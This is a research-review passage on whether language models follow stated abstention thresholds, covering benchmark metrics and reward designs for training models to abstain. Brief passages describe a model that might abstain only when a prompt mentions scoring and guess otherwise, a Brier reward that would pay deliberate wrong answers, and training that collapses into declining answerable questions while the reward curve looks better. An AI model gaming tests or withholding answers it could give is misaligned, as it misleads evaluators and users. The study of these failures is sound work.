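*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separates these explanations. A model can follow a stated threshold only if abstaining is an available reply, the model compares a probability with the threshold, and that probability is a usable estimate. An instruction that only names the abstention reply meets the first condition and can raise abstention by itself.

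Moon tested 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each checkpoint answered the same 500 trivia and popular-knowledge questions with Kalai and colleagues' rule in the prompt. In half of the conditions, Moon added a line that limited the reply to an answer or the words "I abstain". The table shows the share of questions on which each model abstained, and includes two larger or different models that Moon tested for comparison.

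| Models and prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 checkpoints, no added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| 12 checkpoints, added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B, no added line | 7% | 19% | 17% | 19% |
| Qwen3-14B, added line | 42% | 63% | 66% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B, no added line | 10% | 28% | 32% | 29% |
| Mistral 7B, added line | 30% | 50% | 49% | 50% |

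At t = 0.75, the added line raised average abstention in the 12 checkpoints from 20% to 91%. Under the rule, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should increase abstention, but it lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

Other changes in wording affected abstention more than the threshold did. At t = 0.75, two paraphrases of the rule led to 35% and 10% abstention. A sentence instructing the model to say "I don't know" if it didn't know, with no threshold, led to 55%.

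A high abstention rate at one threshold, such as the 91%, doesn't show that the model is applying that threshold, because the added line can raise abstention by itself. The rate also doesn't show which questions the model declined. Moon therefore recommends reporting how decisions change with t and which questions the model answers, along with the abstention rate.

An abstention rate of 93% at t = 0.5 leaves little room for an increase, but four of the comparison models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the added line, and their rates still rose by at most 3.4 points. Moon concedes that constant abstention follows the rule if a model gives nearly all of its answers less than a 50% chance of being right. The final version of OLMo 3, for example, declined 483 of 500 questions at t = 0.5, and 32% of its answers to those questions were right when the prompt forced it to answer. This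 model may have been following the threshold with poor estimates of its own accuracy.

Poor estimates can't explain why a model would decline a question at t = 0.5 but answer it at t = 0.9, because a model whose estimates stay the same must decline at both. Without the added line, the checkpoints made this reversal on 13.5% of questions on average, and one did so on 40%. The experiment can't rule out that the stated threshold itself changed a model's estimates.

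Moon also showed each checkpoint its own answer with a stated probability that it was correct, so the model didn't have to estimate that probability itself. The model then chose whether to give the answer. With a stated probability of 80%, it should give the answer at t = 0.5 and withhold it at t = 0.9. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.04 on a scale where 1 means a sharp response to the threshold and 0 means none. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, but raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 had increased its abstention on real questions by only 3 points, so its ability to compare two numbers in a prompt didn't carry over to decisions about its own answers.

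These are small models, and none of the four families' final versions abstained detectably more at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.75 on a version of SimpleQA. The frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested usually did adjust to the threshold. Larger models depart from the rule in other ways. Moon cites Kumaran and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when told to use a threshold of only 10%.

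### Payoffs, confidence and principles

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tried a longer prompt with a request for a confidence score, the payoffs, and five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. Their standard payoffs are +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". If p is the probability that an answer is right, answering has an average payoff of 2p − 1, which is higher than 0.4 when p is above 0.7.

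To find out whether abstentions hit the right questions, Zong and colleagues let the model answer or abstain, then made it guess wherever it had abstained. This shows which errors the abstentions prevented and which right answers they withheld. Their summary measure is

J = (share of wrong answers withheld) − (share of right answers withheld).

Perfect selection gives 1. Abstaining at random gives 0 on average, and so does always abstaining. The table compares three prompts or rules on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. The third column shows results for a rule that ranks answers by the model's stated confidence and gives as many answers as I-CALM.

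| Model | "Say I don't know if uncertain": coverage and J | Cut-off on stated confidence: J | I-CALM: coverage and J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 29%, 0.35 | 0.48 | 56%, 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70%, 0.31 | 0.33 | 71%, 0.38 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2%, 0.01 | 0.28 | 45%, 0.49 |

The plain instruction made Llama abstain on almost everything, another case of high abstention without selection. I-CALM avoided this and beat the cut-off on two of the three models. Zong and colleagues report that it improved J by an average of 28.7% over the best alternative with the same coverage, but this average combines gains of 78% on Llama and 16% on Gemini with a loss of 8% on GPT-5 mini.

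Tests with extreme payoffs showed that decisions to answer or abstain followed the stated payoffs only loosely. With a penalty of 100 points per error, GPT-5 mini should answer only when its confidence exceeds 99.4%. It still answered 69% of the questions, and 42.5% of these answers were wrong, so it lost an average of about 42 points per answer. Its abstentions barely differed from those under a penalty of 1. When abstaining earned 40 points and a right answer earned 1, it should never have answered, yet it gave 68% of the answers it had right.

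The reward for abstaining had a larger effect than the penalty. Moon suggests this is compatible with the flat response to t in the open checkpoints if the presence of a reward matters more than its size. That would also explain why naming "I abstain" as a reply has such a strong effect.

### A threshold outside the model

A program can apply the threshold if the model doesn't. Moon took the answer each checkpoint gave when told never to abstain, and returned it only if the model's P(True), its probability that the answer was correct, exceeded t. Raw P(True) was too poorly calibrated to compare with t, so Moon first used graded answers to recalibrate it. The table compares this external threshold with the prompt that names the abstention reply, averaged over the 12 checkpoints. The last three columns give the average points per question above the score for always abstaining.

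| t | Coverage: prompt | Coverage: external | Accuracy on answers: prompt | Accuracy on answers: external | Gain: prompt | Gain: external | Gain: perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% | 0.025 | 0.092 | 0.237 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.119 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% | −0.005 | 0.001 | 0.047 |

With the external threshold, raising t never increases the number of answers. At t = 0.5 it scored clearly higher than the prompt, mainly by answering more questions. At 0.75 the difference could be due to chance, and at 0.9 both were close to always abstaining. The external threshold's accuracy at 0.9 was 89%, just under the threshold. Perfect selection would have scored far higher at every threshold, so most of the loss comes from a confidence score that ranks answers poorly.

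These results convert the scores using graded answers to the same 500 questions, with each question's estimate based on the others. When Moon converted the scores using trivia questions and applied them to PopQA, the model with the external threshold answered 29% of the questions at t = 0.75 and did worse than if it had always abstained. Converting with PopQA and applying the scores to the trivia questions made the threshold too strict, though it still did better than the prompt at t = 0.5. An external threshold can therefore fail on a new kind of question, as can the guarantees based on held-out data.

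### Two measures that rank models differently

Some public rankings now penalise errors. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. As Artificial Analysis (2025) announced, the score adds 1 for a right answer, subtracts 1 for a wrong one and leaves abstentions at 0. The break-even probability is therefore 0.5. An updated version has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports two measures alongside accuracy:

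net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / (all questions)

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partial answers + abstentions).

The hallucination rate divides by the number of questions the model didn't get right, whereas selective risk divides by the number of answers given and generalized risk divides by the number of all questions.

In the copy of 1 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 at its maximum setting had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. It therefore answered 68 − 46 = 22% of the questions wrongly. The other 10% were abstentions or partial answers, so its hallucination rate was 22/32, or 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, so it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its net score was outside the top three.

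Claude therefore leads on accuracy, Carbon on net score and Argon on hallucination rate. Net score also depends on the penalty. If the penalty for each error were 3 points instead of 1 and the answers stayed the same, Carbon would score about 45 and Claude about 2.

Small models show what the hallucination rate leaves out. The table uses figures for the earlier version of the test. They come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* as of 5 September 2026 and from two posts by Artificial Analysis (2026), one for each small model, published in May and September. The right and wrong shares for MiniCPM5-1B follow from its net score and hallucination rate. Rounding accounts for small mismatches.

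| Model | Right | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum setting) | 67% | 24% | 43 | 73% | 26% |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 8% | 21% | −12 | 22% | 72% |
| MiniCPM5-1B | about 0% | about 1% | −1 | 1% | more than half |

MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate of any model on the earlier version because it declined almost every question, and it could answer almost none of them correctly. MiniCPM5-2B has a much lower hallucination rate than Claude, but nearly three-quarters of its answers are wrong, so someone who relied on them would be far worse off than someone who relied on Claude's. The net score puts Claude well ahead, but it also ranks MiniCPM5-1B, which answers almost nothing, above MiniCPM5-2B, which answers 29% of the questions.

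The hallucination rate also rises when a model turns an abstention into a right answer, because the numerator stays the same while the denominator shrinks. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, version 5.0 of the firm's overall ranking gives accuracy a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Suppose Claude Fable 5.1 had answered correctly on one more question in every hundred, where it had abstained. Its accuracy would rise from 68% to 69%, which adds 0.10 points to its overall score. Its hallucination rate would rise from 22/32 to 22/31, which subtracts 0.11 points. Its overall score would therefore fall slightly, even though it answered more questions correctly. Scoring each question with a fixed penalty for errors avoids this problem.

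### Questions without an answer

SimpleQA and PopQA contain only questions that have a known answer. AbstentionBench (Kirichenko et al., 2025) measures abstention on unanswerable questions and reports that reasoning LLMs fail on them. Newer models may do better.

No answer to such a question can be correct, so p is zero and abstaining is better at any threshold t above zero. The hard part is noticing that information is missing, which is a different task from judging one's own knowledge. One example in HELM describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing the scene of a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The correct reply is that the text doesn't identify the bomber, and a model could know a great deal about both religions and still fail to notice this.

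A model that always abstained would get full marks on a test with only unanswerable questions, so the test also needs answerable ones. Good results on one kind of question don't imply good results on the other. Semantic entropy, for instance, detects many factual errors, but in the study by Nguyen and colleagues it was close to chance at identifying unanswerable questions.

### Who sets the threshold, and does it address the cause?

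How much harm an error does depends on the situation. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented expansion of an acronym with a false statement about how much weight an elevator can carry. They don't claim to know the right threshold t for either. They argue that a test can use several thresholds, even arbitrary ones, as long as it states them, because it then measures whether the model adapts to the stated threshold.

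Stating the scoring rule settles how to grade a test fairly, but users rarely state a threshold. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use. A model could learn to abstain whenever a prompt mentions scoring and keep guessing otherwise, and a test with a stated rule wouldn't detect this. Moon found that a single added line can change abstention by 70 points, so the concern is practical. Testing the same questions with and without the rule would show how far the behaviour depends on it.

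Users may also dislike a model that often declines. GPT-5-mini gave no answer to 63% of the SimpleQA questions, and someone who wants ideas for a quiz team may prefer a guess. Open rubrics can allow for this by setting t = 0. But they put every reply into one of three categories, and people can also express doubt by saying "I think", leaving out a doubtful detail or asking what the questioner meant. Kalai and colleagues accept that the three categories are a simplification and would like tests to give credit for such replies.

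The claim that test scores are a main reason why hallucinations persist is the hardest to establish. Kalai and colleagues trace the first cause to pretraining, which produces errors before any benchmark is involved. Their experiment shows that accuracy scores would discourage a developer from adopting one safeguard, but not that developers have rejected safeguards for this reason. Developers can also use private tests that penalise errors to choose between models, whatever public leaderboards count. Three of the paper's four authors work or used to work at OpenAI, but the paper reports no evidence from inside the company on how it makes these choices.

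The best net score on the earlier version of AA-Omniscience rose from 4.8 when the test appeared in November 2025 to 44 by September 2026. This rise fits the incentive argument but doesn't prove it. Developers may have responded to a test that penalises guessing, but models can also answer more questions correctly than they could a year earlier, and either could raise the net score.

Open rubrics could still work even though most of the models in Moon's results didn't follow the rule. No one had trained these checkpoints to follow stated thresholds. Kalai and colleagues expect the scores to work by influencing which models developers build and release, and a test can do that even if current models fail it. Whether open rubrics succeed depends on whether training with such scores teaches a model to abstain on the right questions.

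## Training language models to abstain

A developer can train a model to abstain by fine-tuning it on questions paired with the replies it should give. R-Tuning, a method from 2024, builds a training set that teaches the model to answer the questions it seems able to answer correctly and to admit uncertainty on the rest.

A known problem with this training is that a model can learn to abstain too often, or learn the phrase for abstaining without learning when to use it. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several versions of LLaMA3-8B, an open model, on the same set of questions that people had typed into Google, with five retrieved Wikipedia passages for each question. The R-Tuning version got 22% right and 14% wrong, and abstained on the rest. A version rewarded only for right answers answered almost everything, getting 49% right and 50% wrong. R-Tuning therefore gave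 36 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 27 fewer right ones.

Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain under a stated threshold t. With t = 0.75 in the prompt, it answered 1% of questions. When Moon added the line "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered at least 93%. The model chose its abstentions no better than a control trained on another model's successes and failures. It had apparently learned which questions are hard in general rather than which ones it could answer itself. Qwen2.5-7B chose slightly better when trained on its own successes and failures than when trained on another model's.

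### When three rewards favour abstaining

Reinforcement learning needs no target replies. The model samples several replies to each question, a grader scores them, and training makes the replies that beat the group's average more probable. Let a right answer earn a, an abstention b and a wrong answer c. With probability p of being right, answering earns p · a + (1 − p) · c on average, so a policy that maximises reward abstains when

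p < (b − c) / (a − c).

The usual rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer put the break-even confidence at zero, as ordinary test scores do. TruthRL (2025) changes the rewards to 1, 0 and −1, which puts it at 0.5. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, keep the −1 and vary the abstention reward from −0.95 to 0.3, which moves the break-even confidence from 2.5% to 65%. They report that this directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, vary the penalty for a wrong answer instead. Their rewards of 1, 0 and −λ put the break-even confidence at λ/(1 + λ), the same rule as for a test with a stated penalty.

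Other methods vary the abstention reward by question. *TIAR* (Pan et al., 2026) sets it to 1 − 2p̂, where p̂ is the share of the model's own attempts that are correct. If a quarter of the attempts are correct, abstaining earns 0.5 and answering loses 0.5 on average, which is twice the gap under a fixed reward of 0. The break-even accuracy stays at 0.5, so this reward strengthens the training signal without making the model more cautious. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that search for information, and adjusts the reward when a batch contains too many or too few refusals.

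### Why training can collapse

A reward-maximising policy would follow these break-even points, but training may never reach that policy. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of being right on the easy half of the questions and a 20% chance on the hard half. Early in training, it answers every question with the same probability s, and 55% of its answers are right.

| Penalty λ | Break-even | Average reward for answering everything | Direction of training | Average reward for answering only easy questions |
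|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | +0.10 | Towards always answering | 0.40 |
| 4.5 | 0.82 | −1.475 | Towards always abstaining | 0.225 |

The best policy under both penalties is to answer only the easy questions. To find it, the model must learn to distinguish easy questions from hard ones before s gets too close to 0 or 1, because the training signal disappears at both ends. At s = 0.001, 99% of groups of eight samples contain only abstentions. All eight samples in such a group receive the same reward, so none scores above the average and the model learns nothing from that group.

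The opposite case is a group of samples with no abstentions. Terven and colleagues give a correct answer a reward of 1 − t, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t. They point out that raising t lowers every reward in such a group by the same amount. Subtracting the group's average removes the change, so a model that never abstains gets no signal that errors are now penalized more heavily.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analyse the collapse into always abstaining. Developers usually add a penalty for straying from the original model, which ought to pull the model back. Write v for the log-odds of answering, v₀ for their starting value and β for the weight of this penalty. In the example, where the gain is the average reward for answering, training changes v in proportion to

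s(1 − s) · [gain − β · (v − v₀)].

The factor s(1 − s) multiplies both terms, so the pull back shrinks along with the reward signal. If the model started by answering 88% of questions and now answers 0.1%, a β of 0.01 gives a pull of +0.09 against a gain of −1.475, and the model continues to answer fewer and fewer questions. The average reward over all questions rises from about −1.30 towards 0 as this happens, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

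A common training algorithm also changes the effect of the penalty. It divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. In a group with seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer gets a value of −√7 whether the penalty is 1 or 100. A single right answer among seven abstentions gets +√7. When answers are this rare, every penalty therefore acts like a penalty of 1, and the break-even chance of being right becomes 50%. With a penalty of 4.5, the model learns to answer questions it has a 70% chance of getting right, although the stated rewards favour abstaining below 82%.

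Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B. On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from only the hard training questions, and the median stayed at 1.000. A single run with a 7B model collapsed as quickly and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

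The training mixture in these runs was designed so that answering every question would lose points, and the model had to choose between answering and abstaining in its first token. The runs show that collapse can happen, but they don't measure how often it happens in ordinary training. Methods such as TruthRL may avoid it because their penalty for a wrong answer is only 1 and their training questions may be easy enough that answering gains points on average.

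### Reinforced hesitation

Mohamadi and colleagues call their method reinforced hesitation. They first trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B for each penalty λ on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Their algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the penalties kept their intended sizes. With λ = 10, abstention on easy puzzles jumped to 97% around step 80, then fell to 10% by step 300. With λ = 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything.

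They then trained copies of Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics and tested each on 2,538 problems, with 16 attempts per problem.

| Penalty λ | Break-even | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Accuracy on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
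| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

A penalty of 1 removed nearly half of the errors and less than one right answer per 100 problems. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 removed almost eight right answers for each error, which is still worthwhile if an error is ten times as bad as a right answer is good.

The model trained with λ = 1 also scores slightly higher at penalties of 2 and 5 than the models trained for those penalties. At a penalty of 5, it earns 56.4 points per 100 problems, compared with 55.7 for the model trained with λ = 5. Training a separate model for each penalty therefore helped only at 0, 1 and 10. All of these scores may be slightly too high, because Mohamadi and colleagues used the same 2,538 problems to decide when to stop training each model.

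Abstentions can also be used to route problems between models. The most cautious model was queried first, and whenever a model abstained, the problem went to the next one. With all the models except λ = 0, this procedure answered 88.5% of problems correctly and 6.9% incorrectly, using 1.5 queries per problem. It gave slightly more right answers and slightly more errors than the λ = 1 model alone.

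### Rewards that also score confidence

With a fixed penalty, a hesitant error costs as much as a confident one. CalibraRL, the method of Zhang and colleagues, takes the average probability of the answer's tokens as its confidence c and sets the reward to

right: 1 − 0.5 · (1 − c)²

wrong: −1 − 0.5 · c².

The reward is −1.41 for a wrong answer given with 90% confidence and −1.05 for one given with 30% confidence. The reward for abstaining depends on the results of the model's other attempts at the question. If one of five attempts was right, there is an 89% probability that the model's accuracy on that question is below one half, assuming all accuracies were equally likely beforehand. The reward for abstaining is then 0.39, compared with −0.39 if four of the five were right.

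On the questions typed into Google, CalibraRL answered 27% correctly and 12% incorrectly, while TruthRL's fixed rewards led to 34% correct and 19% incorrect. The difference between right and wrong answers was about the same for both, so on this test CalibraRL mainly abstained more often. The results with a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, are stronger evidence for CalibraRL, which gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than TruthRL both on trivia questions and on questions that require combining several documents. Starting from a model already fine-tuned with R-Tuning made the results worse on average for both models.

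Che and colleagues propose to take abstention out of training altogether. The model must answer every question and report a confidence c, and the operator applies a cut-off to c afterwards. If Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

α · Y + 1 − (Y − c)².

The squared term, known as the Brier score, rewards honest confidence, but alone it would also reward deliberate failure. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence receives 0.79 on average, while one that deliberately answers wrong and reports 0% receives 1. With α = 2, the average rewards are 1.39 and 1. Che and colleagues prove that for any α above 1, higher accuracy increases the average reward on every question.

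Since the model always reports a confidence, the signal cannot vanish as it does when a model stops answering. In the 1.5B model, this reward raised coverage from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose too. The confidence came from a linear probe on the model's activations, so the results don't show that a model can learn to state its confidence in words. Wang and colleagues had also found that a reward for honest confidence improved calibration but not ranking, which is another reason for caution.

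### One model for many thresholds

A single model that followed any stated threshold would be more convenient than a separate model for each one. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one by drawing λ at random from the five values in the table and stating it in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points from the lowest penalty to the highest, compared with 34 points across the separate models. A model trained with a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better.

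Training can easily get stuck at the average penalty. Because the reward is linear in λ, a model that ignores the number in the prompt does best by treating every error as if it carried the average penalty. Learning to use the number improves the reward further, but only once the model can already tell likely errors from likely successes.

Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B at thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, then tested it at 0.65 and 0.85, which it had not seen. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share of trivia questions the model answered by 2.0 percentage points. The reduction was 2.2 points in a control whose reward ignored the stated threshold.

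Moon's fine-tuned OLMo model was trained with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. It answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. A version trained with four thresholds answered 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and it almost never answered a question that it had declined at a lower threshold. It beat always abstaining at the unseen thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, but not at 0.75. The evidence for this improvement is a single training run that used 50% more examples, and the request for a short reply still made this version answer 93% of questions. Training with more thresholds seems to help, but no model in these studies followed unseen thresholds reliably.

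### Trained decisions against an external cut-off

Terven and colleagues also compared training the model to decide when to abstain with filtering the original model's answers. Their selector, the small add-on described earlier, predicts whether an answer is right. They used a calibration set of 500 trivia questions to convert its scores into probabilities, and the system answered only if the probability exceeded t. A right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0. The table averages results over t = 0.65 and t = 0.85.

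| Method | Trivia: answered | Trivia: wrong among answers | Trivia: score | Google questions: answered | Google questions: wrong among answers | Google questions: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt, no training | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Reinforcement learning, best of four versions | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Cut-off on the original P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
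| Cut-off on the trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |

Reinforcement learning removed most of the loss that the prompt alone produced. The selector did better still on trivia, and its cut-off moved with the threshold, so coverage fell from 41% at 0.65 to 21% at 0.85. The comparison doesn't show which method is better in general, because the selector was trained on 2,000 questions and the reinforcement-learning runs on 504, and results varied widely between those runs. Making the reward depend on the stated threshold raised the trivia score in two runs and lowered it in the third.

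The selector's calibration did not transfer to the Google questions, where no method beat always abstaining. Trained abstention decisions can also fail to transfer. A CalibraRL model trained on trivia gave more wrong answers than right ones on the multi-document questions.

On competition mathematics, Mohamadi and colleagues compared their models, which were trained to decide when to abstain, with a model trained to state its confidence using Damani and colleagues' method. For the second model, they applied a confidence cut-off matched to the penalty for errors. The two methods did equally well when errors carried no penalty, and reinforced hesitation scored higher at every other penalty, especially the high ones. One possible reason is that a long problem involves decisions before any answer exists, such as whether to keep searching, and training can improve those too.

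Training also saves the step of scoring each answer, but the reward does not guarantee a low error rate. An operator can still test the finished model on fresh questions and apply the binomial bound for held-out data. If the model answers 900 questions and gets 60 wrong, its selective risk is at most about 8% with 95% confidence. A model that misses the target needs more training or an added cut-off, whereas a system that already has an external cut-off only needs a stricter setting. With either approach, the bound assumes that future questions come from the same source as the test questions.

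### Combining the two

The approach with the most evidence is to train the confidence score and keep the cut-off outside the model. Terven and colleagues' selector and Che and colleagues' confidence report both work this way. In a single run with a 7B model, the confidence report reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. Moon had mixed results when training models to state their confidence. Two of three OLMo versions gave a confidence of 29% for almost every answer, so a cut-off could barely distinguish between answers. A Qwen version learned to use 14 different values, and applying a cut-off of 0.75 to them did better than always abstaining.

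An operator can also let the model decline and then filter the answers it does give. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tried this without any training, using a prompt that asks for abstention and a filter based on agreement among samples, stability under rewording and overlap with the supplied text. On 50 questions, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini made no unsupported statements with the prompt alone, and adding the filter did not change their overall results. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the filter reduced unsupported statements from three to two. The filter alone missed seven of ten cases in which two sources contradicted each other, because the models consistently repeated one source's claim. To put a guarantee on a combined system, the operator has to calibrate the filter after training, on the answers the trained model gives when it does not abstain.
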